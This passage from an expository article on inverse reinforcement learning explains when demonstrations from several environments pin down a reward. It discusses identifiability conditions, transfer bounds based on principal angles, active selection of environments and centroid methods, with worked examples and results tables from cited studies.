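The true reward ($D = 0$, $G = 1$) satisfies it, but the shaped reward that sent the agent into the dead end ($D = 9$, $G = 0$) and infinitely many others do too. More demonstrations in this world would make the estimate of the 9 more accurate but wouldn't narrow the choice of reward further.

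Suppose the same demonstrator then acts in a world where the two actions swap destinations. Right is now better by 9 units, so

$$D - 9G = -9$$

Adding the equations gives $D = 0$, and subtracting them gives $G = 1$. The shaped reward fits the first world but not the second, where it wrongly predicts that the demonstrator goes left.

Demonstrations from two worlds still don't determine the overall level of the two rewards at the start. A third world, in which one of the actions keeps the agent at the start, would determine it too, except for a harmless constant added to all four numbers.

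### When two environments are enough

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how much ambiguity about the reward remains after demonstrations in one environment when the demonstrator follows the maximum-entropy model. If every action is available in every state, a reward consists of $|S||A|$ numbers. The demonstrator's policy supplies only $|S|(|A|-1)$ independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to one. That leaves one free number per state, even if we know the policy perfectly.

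They proved that a second environment with the same reward can reduce this to a single constant, provided the two environments differ enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) expresses the condition in terms of shaping. The reward stays ambiguous if shaping it with a potential $\Phi$ in the first environment gives the same result as shaping it with a potential $\Psi$ in the second:

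$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_1[\Phi(s') \mid s,a] - \Phi(s) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_2[\Psi(s') \mid s,a] - \Psi(s)$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_1$ and $\mathbb{E}_2$ average over the next state under the two dynamics, and the equation must hold for every state and action. The demonstrator would behave the same way in both environments with or without the added term, so no demonstrations there could reveal it. Constant potentials always satisfy the equation and account for the harmless constant, but potentials that satisfy it and vary between states are a problem.

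Two demonstrators in the same environment can also be enough if they discount the future differently. The more patient one gives more weight to what follows an action, which helps separate the reward for the action from the value of the state it leads to.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the condition into a computable test. The equation above is a system of $|S||A|$ linear equations in $2|S|$ unknowns, and the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the system has rank $2|S| - 1$. They tested 100 pairs of random worlds with 18 states and five actions, and every pair passed. A pair of 100-state grids also passed, although the grids differed only in how often a random move replaced the chosen one (20% or 40% of the time).

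Some ambiguity about the reward remains no matter how many environments the demonstrations come from. If the agent can't influence part of the state, such as the weather, a reward bonus for sunny days never changes what a demonstrator does, so no demonstration can reveal it. The bonus also does no harm in a new environment, unless the agent there can affect the weather.

Rolland and colleagues therefore asked an easier question, whether every reward that fits the known environments gives the best policy in one particular new environment. They proved that this holds exactly when demonstrations from the new environment would add no information about the reward. They also ran tests in a grid where wind pushes the agent in random directions. The reward learned from demonstrations under four different mixes of wind directions gave the best policy under other mixes as well, even though they never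 managed to identify the true reward.

### Nearly identical environments

These results assume perfect knowledge of the demonstrator's policy. Small errors can matter a great deal when two environments are almost the same.

Suppose the second world isn't a swapped version of the first but a near copy, in which each action leads to the wrong place 1% of the time. The second equation becomes

$$D + 8.82G = 8.82$$

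The two equations still have one solution, $D = 0$ and $G = 1$. But if we overestimate the demonstrator's second preference by 1%, at 8.91 instead of 8.82, the solution changes to $D = 4.5$ and $G = 0.5$. With that reward, an agent in the swapped world has no preference between the goal and the dead end. Measuring the preference to within 1% would take more than 800,000 demonstrations, because this demonstrator goes right only about once in 6,800 attempts.

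Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the yes-or-no question of identification with a measure of loss. They call a learned reward ε-transferable to a set of dynamics $\mathcal{T}$ if

$$\max_\pi V_T(\pi) - V_T(\hat\pi_T) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } T \in \mathcal{T}$$

where $\hat\pi_T$ is the best policy for the learned reward under dynamics $T$, and $V_T$ measures a policy's value there under the true reward. In other words, an agent that optimizes the learned reward never loses more than ε, whichever of these dynamics it meets.

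They also built an example that passes the rank test and still fails badly. It has two states, one of which gives a reward of 1 per step. In both training environments, the agent's actions barely affect which state comes next, so the demonstrator acts nearly at random. A sign-flipped reward, which is higher in the wrong state, fits that behavior almost perfectly. In a third environment, where the agent can choose to stay in the rewarding state, maximizing the flipped reward makes it leave. The loss is about 4.81, compared with a total return of 10 for staying in the rewarding state forever.

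In the example with $D$ and $G$, each equation describes a line, and two lines that meet at a small angle cross at a point that a small error can move a long way. Principal angles extend this idea to rewards with many numbers. The first principal angle between two environments is always zero because of the shared constant, so the second one, $\theta_2$, determines the guarantee:

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma \sin^2(\theta_2/2)}$$

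Here $\hat\varepsilon$ bounds how far each demonstrator falls short of the best policy under the learned reward, and $\eta$ and $\sigma$ are constants that depend on the problem. Halving a small angle quadruples the possible loss. In most problems, the constants make the bound too loose to give useful numbers. With the usual entropy term, the bound grows exponentially with $1/(1-\gamma)$.

The predicted pattern appeared in a small grid with demonstrators in a north wind and an east wind. When stronger winds increased the angle, the learned reward transferred better to a south wind and to a grid with rearranged controls. But Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour used 1,000 to 1,000,000 demonstrations from each demonstrator, and LC-RL had 10 per task.

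### Choosing the next environment

If demonstrations cost more than changes to the environment, it makes sense to choose carefully where to collect them. A robotics lab can easily change an object's weight or friction, for example, but needs a skilled operator for each demonstration. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method that picks the next environment from a fixed list:

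1. Collect demonstrations in each environment in turn, as a warm-up.
2. Estimate the reward from all the demonstrations so far.
3. For each environment on the list, calculate which changes to the reward would alter the demonstrator's behavior there.
4. Collect the next demonstration in the environment that would reveal the most beyond what earlier demonstrations have settled, then return to step 2.

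Step 3 uses the curvature of the best achievable value, a matrix $H_T$ of second derivatives with respect to the reward's parameters. High curvature in some direction means that a small change to the reward in that direction would noticeably change the demonstrator's behavior. Zero curvature means that no number of demonstrations in that environment can reveal the change. In the experiments, the score for an environment is

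$$\log\det\left(I + H^{-1/2} H_T H^{-1/2}\right)$$

where $H$ adds up the curvature from all the demonstrations so far. In the three-place example, the first world reveals only $D + 9G$. After a few demonstrations there, the swapped world has the higher score because it reveals $D - 9G$.

Villin and colleagues proved a bound on the loss in any new dynamics $T$, including dynamics that aren't on the list. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it is

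$$\frac{d_\star d_U}{nm} + g_\perp(T)\,B^2$$

The first term shrinks as the total number of demonstrations grows, with $m$ demonstrations in each of $n$ rounds. In it, $d_U$ counts the independent directions of the reward that the listed environments can together reveal, and $d_\star$ is a similar count that allows for noise. The number of listed environments doesn't appear in this term, so adding redundant ones doesn't slow learning after the warm-up.

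The second term is a bias that more demonstrations can't reduce. $B$ limits the size of the reward's parameters, and $g_\perp(T)$ measures how much the best policy in the new environment depends on directions that no listed environment reveals. Choosing environments well from the list reduces only the first term. Reducing the second requires adding an environment that reveals some of the missing directions.

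### Rewards and policies in unseen dynamics

For their main test, Villin and colleagues generated random worlds with 20 states and five actions. Each method received 100 demonstrations from ten worlds and was then tested on 1,000 new ones. Actions had deterministic outcomes in the training worlds and random outcomes in the new ones. The methods that learned a reward computed the best policy for each new world from its known dynamics, while the two imitation methods each used the same policy in every world.

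One imitation method was behavioral cloning in a single training world. The other, RIME, trains one policy to imitate experts in several worlds so that it still works when the dynamics vary.

The table gives the worst loss over the 1,000 new worlds, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 runs. Lower numbers are better. In the "uniform" sets, the designers tried to make all the training worlds differ from one another by a similar amount. In the "arbitrary" sets, some worlds differed much more than others.

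| Method | Training worlds | Uniform sets | Arbitrary sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRL, active choice from the start | Several | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| IRL, active choice after a warm-up | Several | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| IRL, environment design (an earlier active method) | Several | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| IRL, each world in turn | Several | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL | One | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| GAIL | One | 26.62 | 96.06 |
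| Behavioral cloning | One | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| RIME | Several | 4.91 | 24.47 |

With one training world, the learned reward did worse than the cloned policy on both kinds of set, by about 3 and 4 points, with standard errors below 0.2. This was despite the reward being paired with a perfect planner and full knowledge of each new world, the same advantage that LC-RL had over its clone. Evidently, planning well with a reward that mixes the goal with the old dynamics can be worse than not adapting at all.

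The true rewards may have made this test especially hard for single-world IRL. Every combination of state and action had a random reward, so restricting the learned reward to depend only on state couldn't have helped. Rewards for reaching a fruit bowl have a much simpler structure.

On the uniform sets, most of the benefit came from training in several worlds rather than from learning a reward. The loss fell from 15.05 with cloning to 4.91 with RIME, and the best reward method lowered it by only 2 more points. A policy that never adapted to the new world therefore achieved about five sixths of the improvement.

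Rewards had a much larger advantage on the arbitrary sets. RIME did worse there than cloning from a single world, and its loss was almost twice that of the best reward method. The three-place world suggests why. Experts pursue the same goal by going left in the original world and right in the swapped one, so a single policy that doesn't know which world it is in can't imitate both. A policy that received the dynamics as an input could in principle learn both behaviors, but the comparison doesn't include such a policy.

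Using several training environments wasn't enough by itself. On the arbitrary sets, the reward learned by visiting each environment in turn had a loss of 19.59, barely better than cloning's 20.01. Choosing the environments actively lowered the loss to 12.63. Much of this gain didn't depend on watching the demonstrator first, since a version that planned all its choices in advance, from the dynamics alone, reached 12.64 with the best of three scoring rules.

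The search for uniform sets aimed for a second principal angle of 45 degrees, but the average was under 2 degrees, compared with about 33 degrees in the arbitrary sets. The two-environment guarantee would suggest better transfer from the arbitrary sets, yet their losses were about four times as high. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour had warned that their bound may be loose with more than two environments, and these results suggest that angles between pairs are a poor guide to how much ten environments together reveal about the reward.

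When the training worlds were equivalent, so that a reward from one transferred perfectly to the others, all the methods, including imitation, performed about equally well on those worlds because a learned reward had little to correct.

### Mazes with no way to the goal

Villin and colleagues also tested their method on mazes with 49 cells. The agent earned rewards by waiting in any of three goal cells, whose values varied. Each list contained 100 mazes with the same start and goals but different walls. About a third had no route to any goal.

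When the learner actively chose mazes from the start, it needed only 20 demonstrations to reduce the worst loss across the list to the level it reached after 100 when it visited the mazes in turn. At least 80 of the mazes had no demonstrations in the active run, so the reward transferred to unvisited layouts. But the goals stayed in the same cells throughout, and the learner knew every layout when it chose where to collect demonstrations.

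The method often chose mazes with no solution. If walls block every goal but leave plenty of open floor, the demonstrator wanders at random, which shows that all the reachable cells are worth the same. A successful demonstration reveals less about those cells, because a large reward at the goal can hide small errors along the way.

The warm-up that the proof requires did not help in either the mazes or the random worlds. Choosing all the mazes in advance did worse than visiting them in turn, so responding to the demonstrations helped in this test.

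### When only one environment is available

When demonstrations come from only one environment, choosing among the rewards that fit them requires an assumption. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, sort existing methods into three groups. Some use an arbitrary reward that fits, which often fails in practice. Others choose the policy with the smallest worst-case loss over all the fitting rewards, which can be overly cautious and hard to compute. The rest minimize the average loss over those rewards.

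Lazzati and Metelli take the third approach. A policy's expected return is linear in the reward, so the policy with the smallest average loss over the rewards that fit the demonstrations is the best policy for the average of those rewards, which they call the centroid. They derive a formula for the centroid, so the agent only has to plan for one reward.

Averaging over infinitely many rewards requires some limit on their size. A common choice gives equal weight to every reward whose values lie between −1 and 1. Lazzati and Metelli show that this makes some policies more likely than others before anyone has seen a demonstration, and they choose a different limit to remove that bias.

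The limit on the reward numbers can matter as much as the data. In the three-place world, if every number lies between −1 and 1, then $D$ can't exceed 2. The equation $D + 9G = 9$ then forces $G$ to be at least 7/9, and every reward that fits the demonstrations sends the agent to the goal in the swapped world. If the numbers may lie between −10 and 10, the shaped reward is possible again. A tight limit rules out the shaped reward, as a second environment would, but it would give the wrong answer if the demonstrator strongly preferred going left.

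Hao and colleagues also settle the ambiguity by assumption, fixing the reward for a reference action in every state. They then study the remaining estimation errors. The usual procedure estimates the reward from the old environment, then treats that estimate as correct when computing a policy for the new one. Their method solves for the reward and the policy together, so the reward estimate can adjust as the method computes values in the new environment. They proved that this cancels most of the effect of a poor fit to the old environment, but not the effect of misjudging the dynamics.

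One test of joint estimation used simulated sepsis patients, with 128 states and eight combinations of treatments. The new environment had altered dynamics, and expert demonstrations were scarce. Compared with the two-step method, joint estimation cut the squared error in the estimated value of each state from 83.38 to 6.74. Yet transfer barely improved, with the loss from following the resulting policy falling only from 0.171 to 0.168. The two-step method's value estimates were inaccurate, but its policy mostly chose the same treatments.

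### From small grids to houses

The worlds in these experiments had at most a few hundred states, and the learner generally knew or could sample their dynamics. None of the studies used language. Villin and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and in their tests each combination of state and action had its own weight. Learning about one state therefore doesn't help the learner predict rewards in another, so it couldn't recognize a fruit bowl in a house with entirely new states. They suggest applying the method to the last layer of a neural network, but haven't tested this.

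LC-RL already trains one reward in many houses, but those houses aren't necessarily varied. The same reasoning suggests choosing houses that rule out alternative explanations, such as the reward merely detecting a kitchen table, even where nobody can calculate the curvature.

The result about unsolvable mazes is harder to apply to household tasks, because the demonstrators in these studies know the whole map. The equivalent test seems to be asking someone to find a fruit bowl in a house that doesn't have one, to see whether they are drawn to the kitchen table anyway. If they don't know the bowl is missing, they would probably search the kitchen first, and IRL could mistake that search for a preference for the kitchen table.
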